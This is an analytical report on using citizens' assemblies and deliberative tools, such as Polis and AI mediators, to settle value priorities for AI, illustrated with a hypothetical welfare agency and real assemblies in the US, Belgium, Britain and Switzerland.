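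The agency could instead seek out the people its AI system would affect most. Claimants know what two weeks without money does to a household, which hardly any other participants will know. But they also have an interest in the result, so a panel made up only of claimants might well give little weight to cost, and taxpayers could reasonably refuse to be bound by its ranking. Choosing the claimants is also difficult, because if the agency asks a charity to suggest some, it will mostly meet people the charity already helps.

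A value priority applies to everyone, so a lottery is the best starting point. But a lottery can leave a small group almost unrepresented. If 4% of adults claim the benefit, 60 members drawn at random will include two or three claimants on average. The chance of drawing none is 9%, and the chance of drawing at most one is 30%. A lone claimant would have to speak for all the others, including students between jobs and people who can't leave their beds.

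Reserving six seats for claimants would lighten that burden but leave them a small minority in any vote. Alternatively, a separate group of claimants could work out its own ranking first and present it to the assembly. This seems better when the affected people disagree among themselves, since six members can represent only a few of their views. It also separates what claimants want from what a cross-section of the public thinks after hearing them, two things officials tend to confuse.

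### Local, national or global

*The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025) bases its argument for acting locally largely on whether an assembly's decisions are carried out. No public authority "with teeth" exists at the global level, so nobody can enforce what a global assembly decides. In 2022, a global citizens' assembly on climate produced a declaration of seven broad, one-sentence statements, one of which called the Paris Agreement humanity's best chance. Verhulst and Chwalisz find it hard to point to any concrete effect beyond the participants' own experience.

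They also argue that AI in a hospital or a school raises different questions in different places, and that people trust a process more when they can watch and influence it directly. A city assembly could, for example, decide how local schools may use AI. For European law, they suggest either an EU-wide assembly or national ones that all answer the same question. Chwalisz runs DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, so the scepticism about a global one carries some weight.

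A city's power is limited, though. It can refuse to buy a system, but it can't change how a company on another continent trains the underlying model. Welfare rules usually come from a national parliament, and an assembly of one city's residents couldn't set them for the whole country. It makes sense to hold an assembly at a level where some authority can act on its result and its members resemble the people the result will affect. For a benefits system, the national level meets both conditions. For the most capable AI, the two conditions conflict, because the dangers are global but the US and Chinese governments hold most of the power to act.

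Landemore and Tang want a 100-member assembly on the pace of frontier AI. If its members matched the world's population, India and China would have about 17 each, the United States four, and Britain on average fewer than one. That would fairly reflect who bears the risk, but an American president would probably see it as a reason to ignore the result.

Since 2026 a coalition called the Citizens' Track on AI has been trying to connect the levels. Its members include Connected by Data, a group that helps communities gain a say over data and AI. Davies proposes in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that bodies such as the United Nations create "docking points", places on their agendas where they must hear and consider the results of public deliberations held around the world. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes three formats: short community conversations,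 longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. In September 2026 the coalition was still designing a toolkit for community assemblies, according to its website.

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls the session the first international AI forum to include all 193 member states alongside companies and civil society. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

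The Data Tank, which Verhulst co-founded, is among the plan's supporters. The plan avoids some of the trouble with a single global assembly, because a town's assembly can influence its own council whatever the UN does. But nobody can combine the results if one community recruits by lottery and another by word of mouth, and if they answer different questions. Diplomats could usefully learn why people in Nairobi and Leeds worry about AI, but not how people worldwide rank safety against growth. A docking point also guarantees a hearing only at a forum that can't make binding decisions.

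### Whether everyone else must defer

Some political theorists would let citizens' assemblies make decisions instead of only advising. The philosopher Cristina Lafont is the best-known opponent of this idea. *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (Lafont, 2017) criticizes two claims that advocates make together. The first is that deliberation filters first impressions into considered opinions, and the second is that a lottery makes the group a mirror of the people. Lafont argues that neither claim can justify giving assemblies the power to decide without undermining the other.

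If the members deserve power because they decide well, there is no particular reason for them to resemble the population. A group that included more experts or some foreigners, or excluded the people most likely to be biased, might decide even better. And if the public's unfiltered opinion deserves so little weight, it is hard to explain why the public should vote in elections.

If the members of a citizens' assembly deserve power because they are like everyone else, deliberation weakens their claim to it, because it is supposed to change their minds. Lafont and Urbinati argue in *Why Citizens’ Assemblies should not have Decision-making Power* that the members' views will predictably diverge from those of the rest of the public, who haven't heard the evidence. People outside the assembly must then "blindly defer" to a few strangers whom they didn't choose and can't remove, whereas they can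 vote out a politician who ignores them.

The first half of this argument is weaker when the task is to state values. Adding experts improves a decision only if the subject has recognised experts, and in Christiano's view a society's aims have none. A ranking of values also reflects the priorities of the people who make it, so it matters a good deal whether they resemble the people who must live under it.

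Assemblies are small, which makes it hard to know whether another group of members would reach the same result. Suppose 60 members vote 36 to 24 for human responsibility over speed. Even if they were a perfect random sample, the margin of error would be about 12 percentage points, so a second assembly with the same experts and the same papers could quite possibly have split evenly. An even split would be much less likely if the first vote had been 55 to 5.

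Hélène Landemore's book *Open Democracy* defends choosing representatives by lottery. As the political scientist Mansbridge explains, Landemore separates representation from elections and puts ordinary citizens at the centre of government, in place of the "extraordinary" individuals who win office. A lottery treats people as equals in a way an election doesn't, because a shy person without money has the same chance of being picked as anyone else. Lafont and Urbinati object that an equal chance of ruling gives no power to the people who aren't picked. In a country of 60 million, 60 seats give each person a one-in-a-million chance.

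Other defenders argue that the deference need not be blind. Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), on a blog for supporters of sortition, suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lottery with an elected one, so that the public could scrutinise each bill as it passed between them. Lafont and Urbinati reply that one chamber must prevail when the two disagree. If the elected chamber prevails, the other only advises, and if the lottery chamber prevails, the public must again defer to it. Their reply leaves out weaker powers, such as delaying a bill or forcing a vote on it, which give an assembly some influence without the final decision.

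Lafont's *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational senses of blind deference. Openness helps with the last two. If the agency broadcast its hearings and published the members' reasons, the public would know what the assembly did and could judge whether it made sense. But a claimant who read everything and disagreed still could not reject the result.

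### The claim of elected parliaments

A minister might object that parliament already exists to settle values. Its members answer to voters and see the whole budget. An assembly on welfare may decide that £75,000 a month is a fair price for having caseworkers check refusals, without knowing that the money would come from homeless shelters. At least in principle, members of parliament have to compare those two uses of the money, which a single-issue assembly cannot do for them.

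This is a good reason to leave the final decision to parliament, but it isn't much of a reason to do without the assembly, because parliaments leave so many value judgments about AI to others. For example, a legislature is unlikely to vote on how readily the welfare system should flag a claim. An unelected official or supplier will decide that, so an assembly that advised on it would mostly reduce their influence rather than parliament's.

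Referendums are another way to let the public make the final decision. Irish citizens' assemblies considered same-sex marriage and abortion, and voters then changed the constitution on both. But Lafont notes that if voters never learn of an assembly's reasoning, they decide on their first impressions and the benefit of the deliberation is lost. The months of public argument before the vote therefore matter as much as the vote. Few questions about AI could get that much attention. A principle such as "No one should lose income without a person having looked at the case" might work on a ballot paper, but a rule as specific as a limit of £500 per wrongful refusal would be hard to campaign on.

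In passages that appear in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), Lafont values assemblies partly because they include marginalised people better than most forums do. When an assembly's considered opinion differs from that of the wider majority, a minority can use it to challenge that majority. If polls favoured automatic refusals and an assembly turned against them after hearing from claimants, the claimants could cite the assembly's opinion to the public as well as to the minister.

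Lafont and Urbinati would also have assemblies work on proposals from the public. A civil society group would collect a modest number of signatures, and an assembly would examine the proposal, improve it and rank it against others. Parliament would then have to debate it, or voters would decide on it in a referendum. A claimants' group could start this process before the agency had considered buying an AI system. A trade association could do the same, and would probably find it easier to collect the signatures.

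## How a group works out and records its values

Suppose the welfare agency has its remit and its 60 members, who have four weekends to decide what should give way when speed, accuracy, human contact and cost conflict. Their timetable might look like this:

| Stage | What members do | What they have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Read a briefing and watch the AI system handle sample claims | Shared facts and a list of questions |
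| Hearings | Question engineers, caseworkers and people who lost a payment by mistake | A sense of which facts experts dispute and what an error does to a household |
| Small groups | Talk at tables of about eight with a facilitator, then change tables | Opinions with reasons attached |
| Cases | Decide single claims in which two values conflict | A provisional ranking |
| Drafting | Write priorities in their own words and swap drafts between tables | A few sentences, each with its reasons |
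| Voting | Vote on each sentence by secret ballot | Recommendations, vote counts and dissents |

Specific cases matter most, because members can discuss "accuracy" for a whole day without noticing that they disagree about it. Suppose a mother of two claims benefits on the 3rd of the month and her rent is due on the 17th. The AI system marks her claim for refusal, but one in five of the claims it marks is valid. A caseworker's check takes two weeks. Should the agency refuse her today, so that she can appeal or look for help elsewhere, or make her wait for the check?

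The facilitator then changes one fact at a time, for example by lowering the share of valid claims to one in fifty or lengthening the wait to six weeks. A member who insists on the check at one in five but drops it at one in fifty has shown roughly how far they think speed should give way to accuracy, which few people could say if asked directly.

Members should decide the first few cases alone and in writing, before any expert speaks. This gives quiet members something to contribute and lets the organisers see later who changed their mind. The order of speakers may also matter. People who hear from the engineers first may think of a mistake as a percentage, while people who hear from a claimant first may think of one family's rent. The organisers can test this by having half the tables start with the engineers and half with a claimant.

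### From an opinion to the value behind it

Some members will arrive with a position such as "ban it". A facilitator could count this as a vote against AI and move on, but people want bans for different reasons, and the agency needs to know the reasons. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, describe four kinds of question that they gave a chatbot for interviewing people about their values. A human facilitator can use them too:

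- What good thing is the rule there to protect?
- What do you pay attention to when you make a similar choice yourself?
- Can you remember a time when you acted on this?
- If not, whom do you admire for acting on it, and what would that person look at?

If asked what a ban on AI would protect, a member who supports one might describe a brother who lost his housing payment through a data error and couldn't find anyone to explain it. The member's underlying concern is that someone can explain a refusal and put it right. A ban would be one way to get this, but a caseworker who can both explain a refusal and reverse it might be a better one.

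Klingefjord and colleagues define values as the things a person looks for in a choice because they matter in themselves. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend wants it to be open, and intimate enough for a real conversation, but only the intimacy is a value in this sense. In their trial with 500 Americans, 97% managed to describe such a value, including people who began with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder". People whose first messages sounded ideological felt as well represented by the result as everyone else.

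This kind of questioning can also lead people to abandon their own views. A facilitator who likes AI could turn every call for a ban into a request for better customer service. A simple check is to offer the member, hypothetically, what they seem to want: "If a caseworker could explain and reverse any refusal within a day, would you still want the ban?" A member who says yes objects to machines making these decisions at all, and the group should record that objection.

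Facilitators have a lot of influence at the end of a session, when someone has to sum up. *A 4-Site Public Deliberation Project on the Acceptability of Youth Self-Consent* examined American deliberations about whether young people could consent for themselves to join HIV prevention trials. Facilitators often announced what the group had agreed on without first asking the group. In Chicago, a facilitator short of time summarised the common ground between three small groups and offered to take revisions afterwards. Anyone who disagreed then had to contradict the facilitator in front of everybody. It is safer to let each table write its own summary and have a different table check it.

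### How experts and briefings steer a group

The agency could steer the assembly through its choice of speakers, even if they are all honest. If it invites the engineer who built the system, an economist and a senior manager, nobody may mention that payments are slow because the agency cut its staff, and members would spend four weekends choosing between versions of the AI system. People who disagree about AI should draw up the list of speakers together, and members should be able to call others, much as citizens in Danish consensus conferences picked their own experts.

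Inviting one speaker for and one against can make experts look evenly split when most of them agree. Members can ask each expert how many of their colleagues would agree with them.

The briefing can influence people before any expert speaks. California 100's *California Considers* (2023) describes how 719 Californians spent about 12 hours online in early 2023 discussing 56 proposals for their state's future. Participants watched a three-minute video of what California might look like in 2050 if present trends continued, emphasising climate change, inequality and technology. A video like that could easily increase support for government action. To separate its effect from that of the discussions, the organisers used two comparison groups who took no part in them. One group of 309 people saw the video and another of 484 did not.

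The wording around each proposal is harder to account for. In the published list, the proposal on civics lessons follows a statement that experts find the current lessons outdated and want more participation, discussion and compromise in them. The proposal is that schools should teach exactly that. Support for it rose from 69% to 80%, making it the most popular of the 56 proposals. If participants read the same introduction, they saw an expert endorsement before they heard any argument against the proposal. People who had just given up 12 hours to discuss policy were also quite likely to favour teaching discussion.

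### Showing that views changed

California Considers was a deliberative poll, a method that James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, pioneered more than 30 years ago. It works in four steps:

1. A representative sample answers a confidential survey.
2. The organisers divide the respondents at random into people they will invite to deliberate and a control group.
3. The people who deliberate read arguments for and against each proposal, discuss them in small groups and question experts.
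4. Everyone, including the control group, answers the survey again.

In California, support fell for about two-thirds of the proposals. Support for desalination plants dropped from 77% to 68%, while support for single offices where firms could get all their local permits rose from 62% to 76%. Deliberation doesn't always bring people together. The share who thought the state was heading in the right direction rose from 44.3% to 45.4%, but the share who thought the opposite also rose, from 43.7% to 46.2%, as fewer people took neither side.

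The control group matters because opinions can change for reasons unrelated to the event. Suppose the welfare agency runs a deliberative poll, and support for having a caseworker check every refusal falls from 70% to 52% among the people who deliberate. During the same weeks a newspaper reports on idle caseworkers, and support in the control group falls from 70% to 64%. The event then accounts for 12 points of the 18-point drop.

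This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. In California the organisers invited 2,448 people to deliberate, and 719 (29%) completed the process. People who will give up 12 hours probably differ from people who will only fill in a second survey, and they may react differently to the news. The organisers weighted the answers by age, education and so on, but this corrects only part of the problem. They could have avoided more of it by choosing participants at random from people who had already agreed to attend, and paying the rest to answer the surveys.

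A deliberative poll measures opinions well, but its participants only answer questions that somebody else wrote and never have to agree on a text. An assembly's members do have to agree on one, and an assembly could easily borrow the poll's surveys and control group. It should publish how many members switched in each direction as well as the totals, since 10 switches each way would leave the totals unchanged.

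### Majorities and minority reports

Many assemblies accept a recommendation only if a supermajority, such as 75% of members, votes for it. This stops a narrow majority from speaking for everyone, but it also favours whoever is happy with no recommendation. If 36 of the 60 members put human responsibility before speed and 24 disagree, the recommendation fails and the agency is free to decide for itself.

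Members can avoid some of this by voting on how far a value should give way. Suppose 51 members would have the agency spend at least £250 to prevent one wrongful refusal, 38 would spend at least £500 and 17 at least £750. With a threshold of 75%, or 45 votes, the assembly recommends spending up to £250. With a simple majority, it recommends up to £500. Both limits are high enough to have a caseworker read the file, which costs £250 for each wrongful refusal prevented, but not to hold the compulsory conversation, which costs £750. The members should fix the threshold before they vote, because the same ballots can produce different priorities under different thresholds.

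A minority report lets the losing side explain itself. It should give the number of people who signed it, their reasons and what would change their minds. If nine members wanted no AI because they expected caseworkers to approve whatever it proposed, an auditor could later check whether they were right. But people who know they can publish a dissent have less reason to compromise, so it makes sense to write minority reports only after the final vote.

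### Agreement across groups on Polis

Online groups too large to draft a text together can look for agreement using Polis, an open-source web tool. Taiwan used it to discuss the regulation of Uber and Airbnb. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain the method in *Polis*. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software places people who vote alike close together on a map and divides participants into two to five opinion groups. It then scores each statement by how widely the groups agree with it.

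For each group, the software calculates (*A* + 1)/(*N* + 2), where *A* is the number of people who agree and *N* is the number of votes, including passes. The added 1 and 2 make the fraction less extreme when there are few votes. One agreement from a single voter counts as two-thirds instead of 100%, and a group that hasn't voted counts as a half. The software then multiplies the fractions for all the groups to get the score. Small and colleagues call it group-aware consensus, while *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it group-informed consensus.

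Suppose 100 people vote on how the welfare agency should handle claims, and the software divides them into groups of 80 and 20. Statement A is "Pay most people within a day, even if the AI refuses some by mistake." Statement B is "A person should look at every refusal."

| | Group of 80 | Group of 20 | Total support | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 agree, 73/82 = 0.89 | 6 agree, 7/22 = 0.32 | 78% | 0.28 |
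| B | 52 agree, 53/82 = 0.65 | 12 agree, 13/22 = 0.59 | 64% | 0.38 |

A wins on total support, but B wins on the consensus score because most people in both groups agree with it.

The formula reflects a value judgment that every group should count equally, whatever its size, and that enthusiasm in one group can't easily make up for rejection in another. Small and colleagues defend this as protection against the tyranny of the majority. But the formula can also rank a statement with little support above one that most people back. If all 80 people in the large group backed a statement and nobody in the small one did, it would score 0.04. A statement backed by only a quarter of each group, or 25 people in all, would score 0.07.

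The result also depends on how many groups the software finds. Suppose it splits the 80 people into two groups of 40, and each half votes in the same proportions as the whole. A now scores 0.247 and B scores 0.244, so A wins, although nobody has changed a vote. Anyone who publishes a Polis ranking should therefore show each group's votes and check whether the order stays the same with a different number of groups.

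In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) objects to calling any of this consensus, since the software finds patterns in votes regardless of what the statements mean. A Dutch civic association stopped using Polis after one trial because its leader saw no connection between the statements people supposedly agreed on. Participants can't reply to one another, so nobody has to answer an objection. The criticism seems fair if an organiser treats the top statements as the group's conclusion, but less so if the organiser uses them to start a discussion.

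One weakness of Polis for setting priorities is that people vote on each statement separately. The same person can agree that payments should be fast and that a human should check every claim, without having to choose between them when they conflict. Small and colleagues mention another tool, All Our Ideas, in which people see two statements and pick the one they prefer. This comes closer to showing which value people think should give way, but not how far or why.

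### AI tools in the discussion

Software can also interview people and combine their answers. In 2024, Klingefjord and colleagues used GPT-4 to do both, producing what they call a moral graph. Each participant discussed how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions, such as a request for advice from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The interview produced a card describing what that participant thought worth paying attention to. GPT-4 then wrote short stories about people who moved from one card's value to another's, and participants judged whether the person in the story had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one.

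The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the best value for each situation, the researchers used PageRank, a method that passes support along the arrows. If some people think A is wiser than B, and others think D is wiser than A, D gains from both judgments. Under PageRank, a value that came up often among women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top as more people took part, but it slipped slightly when the researchers counted votes instead. When asked afterwards, 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place.

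The moral graph is a good way to learn from people with relevant experience without choosing them in advance. But GPT-4 wrote each story to make the move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues concede that a convincing story might sway people. They also left out the conflicts that no wiser value could resolve, about 4% of the total, and they have no answer for disputes in which one side must lose. A welfare agency would face such disputes all the time, because money for caseworkers comes at someone else's expense.

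Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, another 2024 system, writes statements on behalf of a group. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member writes a paragraph of opinion. One AI model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in an election, then shows the group the winners. Members vote and write criticisms, and the system redrafts. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

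Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine with 5,734 people. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The preference was modest, at just over 56% according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). That paper also relays the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas never argued that deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that searches for the most widely endorsed wording may choose one that hides the conflict between people's values.

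*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), written by several of the machine's developers, reports that the machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers. After members wrote criticisms, the redrafts gave minority opinions more weight than their numbers alone would have.

When AI only summarises, the error seems to go the other way, against people who think most others disagree with them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on the written opinions of thousands of Americans and scored how well each summary covered each person's view, on a scale from 0 to 1. On tariffs, summaries scored up to 0.08 lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for everyone else. On how AI changes people's lives, the gap was about 0.02. By comparison, the overall scores of the best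 and worst models were only 0.07 apart.

The scores came from another AI model, trained on people's ratings but only moderately good at predicting them. AI also wrote all the summaries, so the test can't show whether human note-takers would have done better. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be fairer.

Most of the people who felt alone in their opinion did not hold an unusual one. Some thought their view was rare when many others had expressed it, and others made a rare argument without knowing it. This should matter to organisers whatever the model, because asking participants whether a summary leaves them out is worthwhile but won't catch every missing view. Someone also has to read a sample of the original comments.

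In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) calls for independent tests of whether an AI tool preserves rare views as well as human summarisers do, and would bar tools that fail. In Weinberg's hypothetical example, a tool reports a split over whether to fund rural clinics or city hospitals as agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Geist found a similar problem in the official summary of Canada's AI consultation. Human facilitators, as in Chicago, can also announce an agreement too soon, so the same test would be useful for them.

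AI can also do jobs that have less influence over the result. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* describes deliberative polls in six middle-income countries in which software ran video discussions in groups of 8 to 10. The software managed the queue to speak, prompted people who had said nothing and intervened when someone was rude. People wrote the briefings and answered the questions.

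*Habermolt* (2026) goes much further and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, because participants still have to read and write even with a fast mediator. But reading and writing are how people change their minds. A claimant's AI representative could report what the claimant thought before deliberation and perhaps guess what they would think afterwards, but the guess wouldn't be a considered opinion until the claimant had thought it over.

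### Whether agreement survives a case

People often agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Recursive Public*, saw signs of this in a pilot that OpenAI funded and Chatham House, a London think tank, ran with two partners. They used Polis to ask an international group about priorities for governing AI, then asked a youth group and a group in Taiwan a narrower question: what principles should guide AI on topics where human rights and local culture or law may differ, and should AI's answers change from place to place?

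| Group and question | Statements | With at least 70% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| International group, broad priorities | 389 | 307 (79%) |
| Youth group, narrow question | 51 | 2 (4%) |
| Taiwan group, narrow question | 75 | 43 (57%) |

In the broad discussion, 77 people agreed and 3 disagreed that the public needs education about the benefits and limits of generative AI. On the narrow question, 144 people in the youth group agreed and 106 disagreed that AI tools should reflect local traditions in very religious countries. At a meeting in Taiwan, most people agreed that AI companies should not decide whether an answer is biased, then argued about who should decide instead.

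The drop from 79% to 4% overstates the effect. The three groups were made up of different people, mostly recruited through the organisers' networks, and about half of the international group worked in or around AI. The process also sent contentious topics to the narrower discussion, so agreement was bound to fall somewhat. Taiwan's 57% suggests that agreement depends heavily on who takes part. Devine and colleagues conclude only that consensus "may break down" on narrower decisions, and the figures don't support a much stronger claim.

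A better test would give the same people the same principle and add a case. Suppose 54 of the 60 members of the welfare assembly vote for "A person must be responsible for every refusal." The facilitator then describes a caseworker who signs 60 of the AI system's refusals an hour, and asks each supporter to write down, without talking to anyone, whether this satisfies the principle. If 28 say yes and 26 say no, the supporters agree on the principle's wording but not on a priority.

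The members then rewrite the principle: "Before the agency refuses a claim, a person must read the file and be able to explain the decision." The new version gets 47 votes, seven fewer than the old one, but 44 of the members who voted for it now give the same answer about the caseworker, so an official can apply it. The facilitator should then test it on a case the members haven't seen, because they may have written a rule that fits only the caseworker example.

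A principle can also fail because it fits every case. Klingefjord and colleagues cite a statement from an earlier Polis exercise, "The AI should always do the right thing", which nobody could use to settle an argument. Their own cards may have a milder form of this problem. Participants were about as likely to pick a card written for a different question (38.3%) as one written for their own (38.2%). The researchers read this as evidence that the values carry over to new situations, but it would also happen if the cards were too general to fit one situation better than another. Members can check whether a principle is too general by asking what the agency would have to stop doing if it adopted it.

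It also helps to have one table apply another table's principle to a case. Like the official who eventually has to use the principle, these readers won't know what the writers meant. If the readers keep reaching different answers after two or three rewrites, the assembly should publish the case, the answers and the reasons alongside the principle. Otherwise the official will have to settle the disagreement alone, probably without knowing it existed.

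## What citizens deliberating on AI have concluded

Between 2023 and 2026, organisers in the United States, Belgium, Britain and Switzerland asked ordinary people to deliberate about AI. None of these groups had figures to weigh like those the welfare assembly had, and several chose their own topics. Their deliberations are still a fair test of whether citizens settle values or mostly propose measures.

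| Exercise | Convener | Question | Participants | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, 2023 | A Syracuse University researcher and the Center for New Democratic Processes | What are the risks and benefits of AI, and who is responsible for harm? | 40 adults from 21 states, chosen by lottery | Eight days online, planned as 40 hours |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | The foreign ministry | How should AI develop in Europe, and what should come first over the next five years? | 60 people chosen by lottery | Three weekends |
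| Making good, 2024–25 | The Ada Lovelace Institute | What is "public good", and how does AI relate to it? | 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton | Research in 2024 and a last workshop in March 2025 |
| Swiss citizens' assembly, 2025 | The AI centre of EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne | Which issues does AI raise, and what should society and politicians do? | 40 people chosen by lottery | Four days |
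| Engaged California, 2026 | The state government | How is AI affecting work and the economy, and what should government do? | Over 2,700 volunteers, some of whom a lottery picked for discussions | An eight-week questionnaire, then small groups |

### Rights and responsibility in the American assembly

Baobao Zhang, the political scientist who led the American assembly, offered members a stipend, laptops on loan and help with childcare, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview from the planning stage. Eight computer scientists and AI ethicists testified about systems built on search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data.

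In *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, Zhang (2024) reports that members saw benefits and dangers in the same systems. They welcomed AI's help with diagnosis but worried about errors and discrimination. They thought face recognition could improve public safety but feared for privacy. They blamed users who misuse AI, but more wanted to hold developers and deploying organisations accountable when it causes harm. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not the companies, to decide who is at fault.

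Members also agreed, without prompting, that a system that violates people's human or civil rights does serious harm even when it is "technically correct". This comes close to ranking rights above accuracy. Suppose the welfare system learns that claims are more often false in one district, where most people belong to an ethnic minority. Even if the pattern is real, refusing honest claimants because of it would be a serious harm under the members' principle. The principle doesn't settle whether the agency should drop the system, repair it or pay compensation.

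Zhang's team presented the results at Brookings in Washington that December. No agency had commissioned the assembly, so none had promised a reply. Two months later Zhang was still urging federal agencies to try the method, and mentioned no official response.

### Belgium's vision for Europe

Belgium held its panel while it had the six-month presidency of the Council of the EU. The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act the previous December, so the panel was too late to influence the Act's aims. But Democracy Technologies (2024) explains that the organisers wanted a European vision for AI rather than comments on a bill. They hoped to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which EU leaders had not yet adopted.

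The ministry sent 16,200 letters, half of them to people in less favourable circumstances, who volunteer less often. About 7% of those invited volunteered, more than organisers usually get. A third of the 60 members were under 25, some of them new voters. Each member received €320, and 57 stayed to the end.

The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) sets out their nine key messages. Members wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach critical use of it, and Europe to invest in several AI companies of its own. On some questions they also judged what should give way:

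- A doctor should make the final decision about a patient. Doctors and machines both make mistakes, but a person can answer for them.
- When AI supports a high-risk decision, such as one about a loan, people should take part throughout and not only have the last word, so that they can explain it or step in.
- An AI system's benefit to society matters more than its energy use. Members accepted the environmental cost of AI that saves lives, but wanted suppliers of useless applications to pay a penalty.
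- The AI Act should treat deepfakes, meaning fabricated images or recordings of real people, as high risk.

On other questions, the citizens named a conflict without saying how to resolve it. They asked for "a balance" between promoting European values and developing AI quickly, and for another between freedom and security in cyber defence. A minister could cite either request to support almost any policy. They admitted that they hadn't reached a developed view on taxes and economic power, and proposed a separate panel.

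The foreign ministry's summary states one of the panel's priorities more strictly than the members did. According to FPS Foreign Affairs, the panel felt that a human must always take part in AI decisions, certainly in a decision to bomb a target. In their own text, the members could accept a machine's decision in war if people controlled the data and the inputs and bore responsibility for the result. An official who read only the summary might well draft a stricter rule than the members had agreed to.

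Officials responded warmly at the closing event on 25 May, but nobody there committed to a particular change. The prime minister said in a video that he had heard the message and would take it into account. A senior Commission official called the report useful to the next Commission. Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, said that the AI Act already contained some of the ideas but that those on education were new. EU leaders adopted the strategic agenda a month later.

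### The charge of citizenwashing

Petit and Oleart (2026), two political scientists who watched all three weekends of the panel, think it mainly lent legitimacy to existing policy. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, they use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the illusion of public involvement while ruling out any serious use of what people say.

Much of their evidence is about the organisers' choices. The questions presupposed that Europe would go on developing AI. The suggested reading included a book by Microsoft's president and another by the head of its AI division. More than 40 experts took part, but none came from trade unions or digital rights groups. The organisers gave no introductory briefing because, they said, it would have framed the discussion. That is a reasonable concern, but the 15 demonstrations of AI products on the first day must have framed it too.

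The most serious charge is that the organisers changed the line-up of speakers for the last weekend because they found members too critical of AI. The panel's average agreement with the statement "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. There was no control group, and the figures don't show whether members learned that some of their fears were unfounded or the organisers talked them out of reasonable ones.

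Petit and Oleart are less convincing about the conclusions themselves. They find little attention to social and environmental effects and a preference for low taxes and private investment. The conclusions do show that preference, but they also include a whole message on the environment, a possible robot tax and a universal basic income. The presidency's own press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics* (2024), pointed out differences between the members' views and the AI Act on deepfakes and the environment. The organisers did not open the large question of whether Europe should want more AI at all, but members disagreed with EU policy on some of the others.

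### Three British communities on the public good

*Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes research in which participants discussed what "public good" meant to them before they discussed AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute worked with community researchers in each location to reach people whom studies of AI often miss. Participants' ideas of the public good included fairness, social connection, and services that let people live purposeful lives. They applied the same moral boundaries to AI. They saw economic growth as only one part of the public good and distrusted programmes that treat social problems as opportunities for AI.

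The institute's researchers condensed this into four expectations and developed them with participants at the last workshop:

1. AI should be fair and support people's own talents.
2. It should care for human and community needs.
3. It should serve future generations.
4. Organisations should use it considerately, and only where it is necessary and effective.

The first three would rule out very little, because no supplier will admit that its product neglects human needs. The fourth is more useful. A welfare agency that adopted it would have to show, before buying an AI system, that hiring more caseworkers wouldn't solve the problem.

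Participants also wanted more local control and expected communities to differ in what they need from AI. This counts somewhat against any single national ranking of values. But the institute set out to study the role of place and chose three distinctive locations, so it was likely to find that place matters. The project was research, and no ministry was required to respond to it.

### Five issues in French-speaking Switzerland

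Most assemblies can't tell how far their volunteers differ from everyone else. The Swiss organisers could, because they enclosed a survey with the invitation. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 734 of the 7,000 people invited answered the survey, and 177 of those respondents offered to attend for four days.

| | Survey respondents | Volunteers | Members |
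|---|---|---|---|
| Has a degree | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Clearly right-wing (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The draw overcorrected for the surplus of graduates but only partly corrected for the shortage of right-wing people. Nine in ten of the people invited never answered, and the table cannot show how they differ from those who did.

Members identified eight groups of issues, kept five, and wrote two objectives for each:

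| Issue | Objectives |
|---|---|
| The role of the state | Adopt a national AI strategy; develop AI in line with human rights and Swiss values |
| Access and healthy use | Inform and train everyone; promote social, cultural and sporting gatherings |
| Work | Anticipate the effects on jobs; support people who lose theirs |
| Origin of content | Label human creations; strengthen copyright |
| Responsible practice | Set criteria for good practice and check them; fight cybercrime |

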